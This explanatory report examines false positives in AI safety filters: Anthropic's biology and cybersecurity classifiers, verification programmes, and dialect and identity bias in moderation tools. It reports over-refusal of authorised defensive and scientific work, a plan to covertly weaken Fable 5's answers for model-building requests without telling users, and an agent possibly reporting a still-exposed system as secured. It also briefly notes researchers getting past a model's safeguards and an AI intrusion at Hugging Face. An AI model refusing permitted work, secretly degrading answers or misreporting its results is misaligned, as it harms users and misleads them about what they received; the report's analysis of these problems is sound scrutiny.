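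*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that the safeguards had also made it impossible for professional evaluators to measure Fable 5's abilities directly. Scores measured with the classifiers on reflect a mixture of two models and can change whenever Anthropic retunes the filter, but turning the classifiers off means testing a product that the public can't use.

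Anthropic can also make a mistaken fallback less of a setback for the user, without changing the classifier, by improving the model that takes over. It released Claude Opus 5 later in the summer and made it the fallback for biology. As *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) explains, biology questions put directly to Opus 5 don't trigger a fallback, because Anthropic considers the model less dangerous in that field. A biologist tired of interruptions could choose Opus 5 from the start.

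### How Anthropic narrowed the filter

In early August, Anthropic announced a correction that had taken several weeks. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail and asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version allowed more harmless requests while still "generally" reacting to harmful and dual-use ones.

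In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If people kept asking the same questions, then about 85% of the biology fallbacks under the launch filter involved requests that the company was willing to allow two months later, which makes them false positives by its own revised standard.

The company also estimated how much the total number of fallbacks would fall in each of its products. This makes it possible to work out roughly how large a part biology had played:

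biology's share of all fallbacks ≈ expected fall in all fallbacks ÷ 85%

| Product | Expected fall in all fallbacks | Implied share due to biology at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai (chat) | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork (an agent for office work) | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% |

The last column assumes that the 85% applies equally to every product and that fallbacks on other topics stayed the same. If these assumptions are even roughly right, the biology filter mostly affected people using the chat service, who ask about symptoms, test results and homework. On the developer platform, more than 90% of fallbacks had other causes, so the correction barely helped.

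It isn't entirely clear what the 85% refers to. In August, Anthropic applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, applied it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September wording is accurate, the correction removed a smaller share of all biology fallbacks than the August wording implied, and biology's share of fallbacks at launch was higher than the table shows.

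The more serious gap is that Anthropic published no false-negative rate for either version of the filter. Fewer false positives can come from a better classifier or from a looser boundary, and Anthropic describes both. If the share of dangerous requests that got past the filter had doubled from, say, 2% to 4%, harmless users would have noticed only the improvement. Outsiders can see how much the correction reduced false positives, but not whether it also let more dangerous requests through.

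### Who stayed blocked

The correction helped patients, students and clinicians, but did much less for professional biologists. Anthropic continued to send requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It explained that such work is dual-use. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom.

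As a result, there were fewer fallbacks in total, but a larger share of them probably fell on specialists, because better rules can't do much for a virologist whose question would worry a careful reader too. If professional researchers accounted for 10 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch, and the new filter still stopped all of those requests, they would account for 10 of the 15 that remained after an 85% reduction. The 10 is an assumption, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact number.

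Two later releases kept this arrangement. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic still directed life sciences research and development to its Opus models, and offered professionals a verification programme that would let them past the filter. The model behind the filter also improved. Nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to a chosen target worked in the laboratory, compared with 10% to 15% typically in the field. As long as the fallback model stays the same, blocked biologists miss out on more with each such improvement.

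Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. On its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic still tells customers that it will flag "many queries" in biology and cybersecurity and send them to less capable models. It invites teams whose legitimate work suffers to apply for verification.

### Limits that users could not see

Biologists at least knew when a weaker model was answering them. Anthropic had planned to limit another group of Fable 5's users without showing them when the limits applied. A paragraph in the original 319-page system card described limits on requests for help building the most advanced language models, such as help with the infrastructure for training a model across many machines or the design of specialised chips. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the paragraph's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" on his blog.

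In these cases Fable 5 would give a worse answer itself instead of handing the request to another model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces Anthropic's list of methods for doing this. The company could alter the user's prompt, steer the model by shifting its internal activations in a chosen direction, or apply a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

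If the affected organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would apply to at least 30% of their requests:

0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

Organisations that train large models probably send much more than average. If they sent ten times as much, the share would be about 3%. Anthropic did not estimate how many of the affected requests would come from people who weren't building a competing model.

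Anthropic's reason was that it didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic thought a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to break those terms.

The protest began within hours. Goldman collected reactions from researchers who rarely agree with one another. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it helped the case of people who see AI safety as a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who helped lead Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, imagined the model becoming "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease needed help with the AI part of the project. Such a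 project might run into both restrictions if the laboratory trains its own models on biological data.

The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that developers who reach the model through their own software would also receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the new notices in a post on *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether. Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate but the secrecy "a serious mistake".

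### Why a hidden error costs more

Suppose a hospital engineer training a model to read scans asks Fable 5 why the training keeps stalling, and a classifier mistakes this for work on a competing language model. If she sees a notice that Opus 4.8 is answering, she can check the answer more carefully or take the question to another company's model. Her loss is then limited to the trouble of switching and the difference between Fable 5 and her next best tool.

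Without a notice, that limit no longer applies. She believes she has the best attempt of the strongest model she can get, so she may spend a week testing a poor suggestion, or give up on a good approach because she thinks even Fable 5 couldn't make it work. She gets the same weaker answer with or without a notice, and the extra harm comes from what she does because she trusts it.

Hidden errors also last longer because people don't complain about decisions they don't know about, so the company loses one of its main sources of information about false positives. It can still review its own records, but a harmless request that the classifier misread looks much like a real violation in them. People complained loudly about the biology filter partly because they could see it working.

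Even users whom no classifier ever flags may suspect that any disappointing answer about machine learning was weakened, once they know that a company does this in secret. Most of these suspicions would be wrong, since the limits were supposed to affect only 3 requests in 10,000, but users can't rule them out. Goldman notes that developers had already complained that year about unannounced changes to Claude Code that made it worse.

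Quietly weakening an answer may waste a real violator's time, whereas a violator who is notified knows the classifier has caught them and can reword the request. The same is true of someone trying to develop a biological weapon, yet Anthropic had chosen to notify users in that case from the start. If it could accept that risk where it feared a catastrophe, it is hard to see why it needed secrecy to hold back a competitor.

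A notice only helps if someone sees it. A user in a chat window sees it straight away, but when software sends thousands of requests overnight, the notice goes unread unless the developer has written code to look for it.

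## Security workers and identity-verified access

Security workers, like biologists, get blocked because their subject can be used to cause harm, and they also often need to type exactly what an attacker would type. For example, someone who finds an unknown program on a company's server has to ask how it survives a restart, which an attacker writing malware would also ask. Anthropic and OpenAI now loosen their filters for people who prove their identity and profession. This helps defenders with an established employer much more than those without one.

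### How often models refuse defenders

The most detailed measurements come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). The study used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. The organisers had authorised the students' work, so any refusal was a false positive. Overall, the models refused 291 prompts (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 at 6.6%.

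All three models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The rates also measure model refusals rather than classifier blocks. The researchers detected refusals by searching the replies for typical phrases, and they counted suggestions to consult a professional and generic advice without usable detail as refusals. Some of the 12.2% were therefore poor answers rather than actual refusals.

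When a prompt contained a security term such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", the models refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% otherwise. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but students wrote these prompts for different jobs, so part of the gap may reflect the jobs rather than the words. The published rates also make it possible to work out how common the terms were:

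share of prompts with security terms ≈ (12.2% − 11.2%) ÷ (30.5% − 11.2%) ≈ 5%

Attackers' vocabulary makes a refusal more likely, but most of the refused prompts contained none of the listed words. About 120 prompts contained at least one, and they produced fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals.

Campbell and colleagues found further support for this when they trained simple classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A classifier that used only the presence of security terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, scored 0.827. Refused prompts also tended to resemble each other. The models seem to have learned to treat a broad range of related meanings as suspicious, including much defensive work, so replacing "exploit" with a milder word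 may not help.

The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points before an attacker finds them), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, and none about reading logs. The hardening figure is hard to explain by vocabulary, because hardening is the most purely defensive of these tasks.

When students mentioned that they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, the models refused 21.8% of their prompts, compared with 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to refuse prompts with such claims more often because attackers make them too. Students may also have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something that sounded bad, so the researchers removed the claims and tried again. Refusals fell to 13.7%. But the paper describes this as rewording the refused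 prompts. If the team reran only those, chance alone would have lowered the rate, because some refused prompts would be answered on a second attempt, while prompts already answered were not retried.

The paper's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts that combined security terms with a claim of permission. By the arithmetic above, it rests on about ten prompts. Claiming permission probably didn't reduce refusals by these models, but it is less certain whether it increased them much.

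This matters more for AI agents than for people. Developers often begin an agent's instructions by stating that it is authorised to investigate threats, which may make the model more likely to refuse. A person can rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently, reporting that it has secured a system that is still exposed.

### Evidence from newer products

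In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new classifier. Developers filed more than 30 complaints about mistaken refusals that month, compared with 2 to 7 a month previously, according to AllMind's *Claude Opus 4.7 has turned into an overzealous query cop, devs complain*, which summarises a report by the technology news site The Register. Some complaints came from customers whom Anthropic had already approved for looser cybersecurity filters, but the approval didn't take effect when they used the model through their own software. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* also describes a surge in false positives affecting developers and researchers.

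Thirty complaints are few for a widely used model, and people complain more readily once they see others doing it. Some of the blocks may also have been technical faults. In a forum post titled *Claude opus 4.7*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported a usage-policy error after asking the model to change a setting from true to false, and nobody established the cause. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Mowshowitz liked the model overall but noted bugs in its deployment and strange refusals "in places they don't belong".

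A better-documented case followed in July, when an AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. This required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, which the safeguards on commercial models blocked. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Fortune (2026) later reported that the commercial models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that the intruder was a combination of OpenAI models.

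Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, described the episode in August as an example of a "safety penalty" that falls on defenders but not attackers. Talos says that OpenAI had removed the attacking model's guardrails for a test, so safeguards slowed only the defender. It also says that switching models delayed the response. Hugging Face mentions no delay in its disclosure, and reports as a benefit that none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left its own machines. It also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

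Talos's broader argument depends on how good the unrestricted alternatives are. It believes open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. If that is right, a serious attacker loses little when a commercial model refuses, and the harm falls almost entirely on defenders who rely on commercial models. But Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. If a restricted model is that far ahead, its filter also keeps a valuable tool from attackers.

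Talos advises companies to measure how often models refuse their security staff and to reroute refused prompts to a model they control. Hugging Face gives similar advice, but its business is hosting open-weight models. To follow the advice, a hospital's IT department would have to pay for hardware and expertise that it may use only in an emergency.

### What the 60% reduction means

Anthropic made its cybersecurity filter for Fable 5 stricter, then loosened it. In June, Amazon researchers got the model to point out software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with the export controls that took Fable 5 offline. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but warned that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

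The new classifier added little direct protection despite those extra false positives. In Anthropic's own tests, many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. But the classifier helped Anthropic resolve the dispute with the government, and programmers may have preferred a more irritating Fable 5 to none at all.

In September, Anthropic announced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets the model search for vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. Someone who asks it to check her own code is now less likely to be interrupted, even if the classifier is no better at distinguishing her from an intruder.

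Elsewhere, the announcement describes the 60% as a fall in interventions per Claude Code session, which would include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. The comparison is with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If those were the stricter safeguards from the summer, some of the improvement reversed the earlier increase.

Fable 5.1 still sends three kinds of work to Opus models: penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits, and scanning compiled programs for flaws. As with the biology filter, the correction helped ordinary users most, while specialists still have to use a weaker model or apply for an exemption.

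### Judging the request instead of the person

Since anyone can claim to have permission, a monitor could ignore such claims altogether. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by what the model would do. One example is a request to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused one version of the request and complied with another that differed only in its preamble.

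The framework rates each request on five properties. *Offensive action contribution* is how much of an attack the model would carry out. It is minimal if a user asks the model to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, meaningful if she also asks for an exploit, and nearly complete if she also wants the model to find targets online and run the exploit against them. *Offensive risk* is the harm the attack could do, taking into account how far it could spread and how easily the victim could recover.

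*Defensive benefit* is how much the answer could improve somebody's security, and *expected frequency for legitimate users* is how often defenders make such requests in normal work. *Technical complexity* is the level of expertise in the answer. It counts both for and against answering, because an expert-level answer gives new abilities to novice attackers and to defenders with little training.

Linder and colleagues leave each company to decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit. They had security experts rate prompts without considering any stated purpose, and they describe the ratings as structured expert judgment rather than objective measurement. The experts judged that the storage request would contribute meaningfully to an attack, pose a moderate risk and offer little defensive benefit. They also thought legitimate users would rarely make it.

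Under such rules, a student would no longer do worse for mentioning that she has permission. Hugging Face would probably have done better too, since explaining the commands from a past attack contributes little to a new one. But an investigator who really needed to search a client's storage for exposed passwords might be refused every time, partly because the frequency rating counts against honest work that is unusual.

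Ignoring intent completely also discards some useful evidence, because although attackers have an obvious reason to claim good intentions, hardly anyone falsely claims bad ones. Anthropic's rules reflect this difference by barring even verified users from making requests with a stated malicious intent.

Linder and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also divide their work into requests that each contribute very little. They cite GTG-1002, an attack that Anthropic described in 2025, and recommend adding controls that review many prompts together. An honest tester's month of work looks suspicious in these account-level reviews.

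Campbell and colleagues want models to get better at recognising intent, whereas Linder and colleagues think the text of a request can't reliably reveal it. Both positions are compatible with a company checking a person's role outside the conversation.

### What verification changes

Verified access separates out a group of users with a lower base rate of misuse, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. Suppose that of 1,000 requests for help with exploits, 990 are legitimate and 10 are malicious. A filter that blocks them all stops the 10 malicious requests but produces 990 false positives. Now suppose that 800 of the legitimate requests come from verified security workers, and one malicious request comes from a stolen verified account. If the company lifts the block for verified users, false positives fall from 990 to 190, and one malicious request gets through.

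The real numbers are unknown, but the example shows why companies might accept the extra risk and why they care so much about how verified users protect their accounts. The requirements below were in force in early December 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of its programme, Daybreak.

| Level | Who can apply | Main requirements | Target for a decision |
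|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Identity or business check, description of the work, secure logins | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only (up to 75 users) | Proof of professional standing, background checks, company-controlled devices | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems (up to 25 users) | The same security controls and more, plus proof of authority to test such systems | None, because the US government takes part in the review |
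| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | For individuals, a paid plan, identity check and hardware security key | Not given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Review of the organisation and its security work | Not given |

Defense Access covers malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a suspected vulnerability is real. Penetration testing and exploit development require Red Team Access. The hospital developer might need either one for her login test. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and the networks that transfer money between banks.

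Individuals applying to Anthropic need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration number. For Red Team Access, a company with its own testing team must provide proof of its security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show the team's competence through professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report. A testing firm can instead rely on a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw.

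Biometric Update reported that OpenAI verifies individuals using a government ID and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Since October, individuals also need at least one hardware security key, a small physical device that proves who is logging in. This makes it harder for a thief to use a verified account. But OpenAI warns that users who lose all their login methods and recovery keys may permanently lose access to their accounts.

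Anthropic says verified users may still run into refusals and classifier blocks during permitted work. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on several of its newest models for Blue users unless their organisation also has Red approval, and GPT-6.2 Astra always requires Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, so they have to choose between the strongest model and the looser filter.

A defender who first discovers during an attack that she needs verification will probably get it too late. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, about as long as Anthropic's fastest review is supposed to take. Even after approval, an administrator usually has to switch the access on.

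### The cost in privacy

Anthropic requires verified users to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse. In April, its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, listed organisations with zero data retention, meaning the company stores none of their traffic, as ineligible. By December, those with an exemption for Fable or Mythos could join the programme and use it internally without storage. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which is a separate arrangement.

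This condition is a greater burden on security workers than on most customers, because an incident log can contain working passwords and details of unfixed flaws. A firm whose clients forbid it to share such material may have to turn down verified access even if it qualifies, or run an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did.

### Biologists have fewer ways in

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme doesn't loosen its biology filter. For biology, the company worked with the US government to set up a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos models for research and drug development. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by August, and in September it said it planned to open the programme to more scientists. At that point, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, described the life-science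 programme as invite-only.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can significantly hinder some researchers doing beneficial work.

An independent security researcher with an ID and a paid subscription can apply for looser filters, but an independent biologist has no comparable route. The greater caution in biology may be justified, because the worst misuse could kill a great many people. As a result, though, verification has so far helped least in biology, where the filter was broadest.

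### Who remains outside

Freelance penetration testers fit these rules badly. Anthropic offers individuals only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. A freelancer who registers a company but has no recognised accreditation would need at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and recent evidence of client work. Each security service for clients also needs a separate approval, including the name of a company officer who signs off. Independent bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws for rewards, are better off because Anthropic doesn't count bounty hunting as client work. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak users serve outside customers and refers them to a separate partner programme.

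Small firms face the same paperwork as large ones, with fewer people to do it. They may also lack the controls that Red Team Access requires, such as company-owned devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Large companies have often already bought these controls for other reasons. The controls are required for a reason, since they reduce the risk that someone steals an account.

Students have the opposite problem, too little professional history. Anthropic excludes users on its free plan and asks applicants to describe their security work, which a beginner may not have. A student's university can apply as an organisation, and a student who hunts for bugs can apply as an individual. Someone who is just learning at home fits no obvious category, and OpenAI rejects individual applicants under 18. The competitors in Campbell and colleagues' study were doing the sort of work the programmes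 are meant to support, but several might have struggled to prove it.

Location can rule people out regardless of their qualifications. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region. In October, Anthropic said it considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A hospital in an excluded country may face the same attackers as one in the United States, with less help from the strongest models.

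Verification systems also produce false positives. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. Anthropic now advises that rejected applicants can try again after seven days. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also apologised for a technical issue in its verification process that led it to remove some individual Blue users' access. Those users had to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access.

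Two posts on OpenAI's forum describe problems with identity verification. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported passing the identity check but still being told that the account might be ineligible. Support said it could do nothing. The user had got into Anthropic's programme instantly. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi described himself as a certified bug bounty hunter whose verification kept failing and starting over. The posts don't show how common such failures are.

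People who can't get verified may end up worse off than if the programmes didn't exist. In the earlier example, 10 of the original 1,000 exploit requests were malicious. After the verified users leave the general pool, 190 legitimate requests and 9 malicious ones remain, raising the malicious share from 1% to about 4.5%. Blocking the remaining honest users now looks more justified, even though their behaviour hasn't changed. The company also has less reason to improve the general filter once its largest customers no longer run into it.

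Anthropic has also tried an approach that depends less on vetting each user. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how a security product can run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. The customer can't redirect the model towards writing an exploit, so the company can offer the product to more people. This works for predictable jobs like scanning code, but a defender facing an unfamiliar attack needs to ask her own questions. Anthropic's own scanning tool also requires an Enterprise plan, which most freelancers can't get.

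Both companies subsidise some defenders. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source security, and in *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for cheaper access. These credits don't help someone who can't pass the identity check.

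## Dialects, languages and stated identities

Verified access can help people whom a filter blocks because of their work, but not people whom it misclassifies because of how they write or who they say they are. Monitors produce more false positives for speakers of some dialects and miss more harmful content in other dialects and many languages.

### Where the bias came from

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the early evidence, which came from classifiers for hate speech on social media. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found that all of them were biased in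 the same direction.

A classifier of this kind learns from examples that people have labelled. If those people mark harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, the classifier learns to treat features of the dialect as signs of abuse. Sap and colleagues found evidence of such mislabelling. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in.

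In a 2022 study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, but less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels could therefore flag Black speakers more often and miss more of the abuse aimed at them.

### The same request in five dialects

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) looked for dialect bias in filters for image generators, many of which check a user's written prompt before the system draws anything. They started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless. A language model, GPT-5.4, rewrote each one in five other varieties of English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts. Each dialect prompt had the same content as its standard version, so any difference in how a filter treated the two had to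 come from the wording.

The table shows the results for NSFW-T, a small open filter, and for OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers can use to screen text.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T: false-positive rate | NSFW-T: harmful prompts caught | OpenAI: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
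| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T caught more harmful prompts in African American English but also blocked twice as many harmless ones, much as if its threshold had been lowered for that dialect. The tradeoff was worse for Chicano English, a dialect of Mexican American communities. The false-positive rate nearly tripled, while the share of harmful prompts caught rose by less than 5 percentage points, so speakers would have many more harmless prompts blocked for little extra protection.

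OpenAI's tool caught fewer harmful prompts in Jamaican and African American English than in standard English, but it flagged about 0.2% of harmless prompts whatever the dialect. The difference in harmful prompts caught was small compared with the 70% that the tool missed even in standard English. Kim and colleagues found a larger drop in German, where the share caught fell from 31.9% in the standard language to 24.1% in Bavarian.

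Some safeguards alter a request instead of blocking it. PromptGuard adds a learned safety instruction to every prompt. It badly distorted about 20% of the pictures for harmless prompts in standard English and 40% to 50% for those in the dialects. The figure was 40% for Indian English, which NSFW-T had treated like standard English. Kim and colleagues measured distortion by how much less the picture matched the request. This measure is rough because a change of style can also lower the match. If it is roughly right, many dialect speakers would get the wrong picture without learning that a safeguard had caused it.

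### Dialect or just unfamiliar text?

Filters may do badly with any text that differs from their training data. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts. A program adjusted the number of errors until each misspelled prompt differed from the original as much as the dialect version did, as measured by a model that represents the meaning of text as numbers. If unfamiliarity were the only cause, the typos should have produced about as many false positives as the dialect.

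Typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a point. NSFW-T counts any score above 0.5 as harmful. It scored a harmless prompt about a boy jumping on a skateboard 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English.

The control produced different results for the other filters. LatentGuard, a third filter in the study, wrongly flagged 8.1% of harmless prompts in African American English, compared with 3.8% in standard English, but typos alone accounted for most of that rise. OpenAI's tool caught fewer harmful prompts in Jamaican English, and typos explain about 60% of that drop. That part of the gap is a weakness with unusual spelling, but it still harms speakers whose dialect has unusual spelling.

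Kim and colleagues conclude that filters wrongly associate the features of marginalised dialects with harm. Jamaican English doesn't fit that explanation well, because NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts in Jamaican English only half as often as harmless prompts in standard English. It seems more likely that the filter responds to particular words and spellings, some of which happen to be common in African American and Chicano English.

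The study's main weakness is that no native speakers wrote or checked the prompts. The team had a different model translate them back into standard English, and an automated judge found the same content in 98.5% of the pairs. This check suggests that the meaning mostly survived, but not that anyone writes this way. One prompt puts "soft light comin' through da window" next to a list of camera settings. If GPT-5.4 exaggerated the dialects, the study may overstate the bias.

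The Chicano English figure is the largest and the least certain. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the harmless Chicano English prompts averaged 0.61 against their originals, compared with 0.56 for pairs of different standard prompts from the same category.

### Words that name a group

A single word can change a classifier's decision. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation tools from Google, its sister company Jigsaw, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, using more than five million queries in 2024. In one experiment, they swapped words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Terms for gay people raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

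They also gave Google's tool 200 hateful and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. People discussing Jewish life on a platform with this filter would have had trouble posting even harmless statements.

Training data may explain why classifiers wrongly flag neutral mentions of minority groups. In HateXplain, a collection of labelled social media posts, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for these groups were labelled as hate. A classifier trained on such data could score well by treating the words themselves as evidence of hate.

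This shortcut also makes the tools more likely to miss hate that names nobody. On one partly machine-written collection of indirect hate, Jigsaw's Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75% of the hateful ones. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" were among the most frequent causes of the tools' errors. A monitor may therefore flag people for naming their own group but miss someone who attacks that group in polite language.

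OpenAI's tool had the least bias in the word-swap experiment, but it still made mistakes related to identity. Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of its false positives by hand and attributed about 10% to reclaimed slurs, which are insults a group has adopted for its own use, and 7% to dialect. OpenAI may have changed the tool since 2024.

### Reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) suggests that newer systems still have trouble with reclaimed slurs. The study used 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs, one racist, one homophobic and one misogynistic. At least five people from the relevant community judged each post, and they considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed. The researchers compared these judgments with the decisions of four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective API.

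The systems agreed poorly with the annotators on all three slurs, and least on the one that Black communities have reclaimed. For that word, nearly every system agreed less often than chance would predict. WildGuard, designed to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. OpenAI's moderation tool often gave reclaimed uses raised scores for hate or harassment, but scored many insulting uses of the misogynistic slur near zero.

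The comparison is somewhat unfair. The annotators judged each post assuming that its author belonged to the group, but a filter that reads only the text has no separate information about the author. WildGuard's developers also built it for requests, and these were ordinary posts. But users do paste such posts into chatbots, for example to ask for a translation or a summary, and a filter would then have just as little information about who wrote them.

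Chance and Chang also tried a simple fix on ShieldGemma, Google's open guard model, whose rules are part of the prompt. They added a sentence saying that reclaimed language does not break the rules. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of use, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for insulting ones. The change would therefore spare some speakers a false positive partly by letting more abuse reach the people it targets.

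### Saying who you are

Users sometimes state their identity directly, and this can change whether a model answers. In an early test, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, put short biographies in front of sensitive requests to GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Its refusals depended on the user's politics:

| Request | Refused when the user was conservative | Refused when the user was liberal |
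|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning | 68% | 40% |

The model also refused requests for restricted information more often when they came from women or Asian Americans. It consistently refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than fans of other football teams.

The team chose requests that GPT-3.5 refused only some of the time, so these rates don't measure how often it refuses requests in ordinary use. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each group. When the requests were for restricted information, two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates, so some of the gaps between groups may come from incidental details in the biographies. The political results are more reliable because they didn't vary in this way.

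*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compares stating an identity with writing in a dialect. The researchers asked two open models to complete about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests began with an introduction such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no introduction, but the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English and the Wikipedia text was unchanged.

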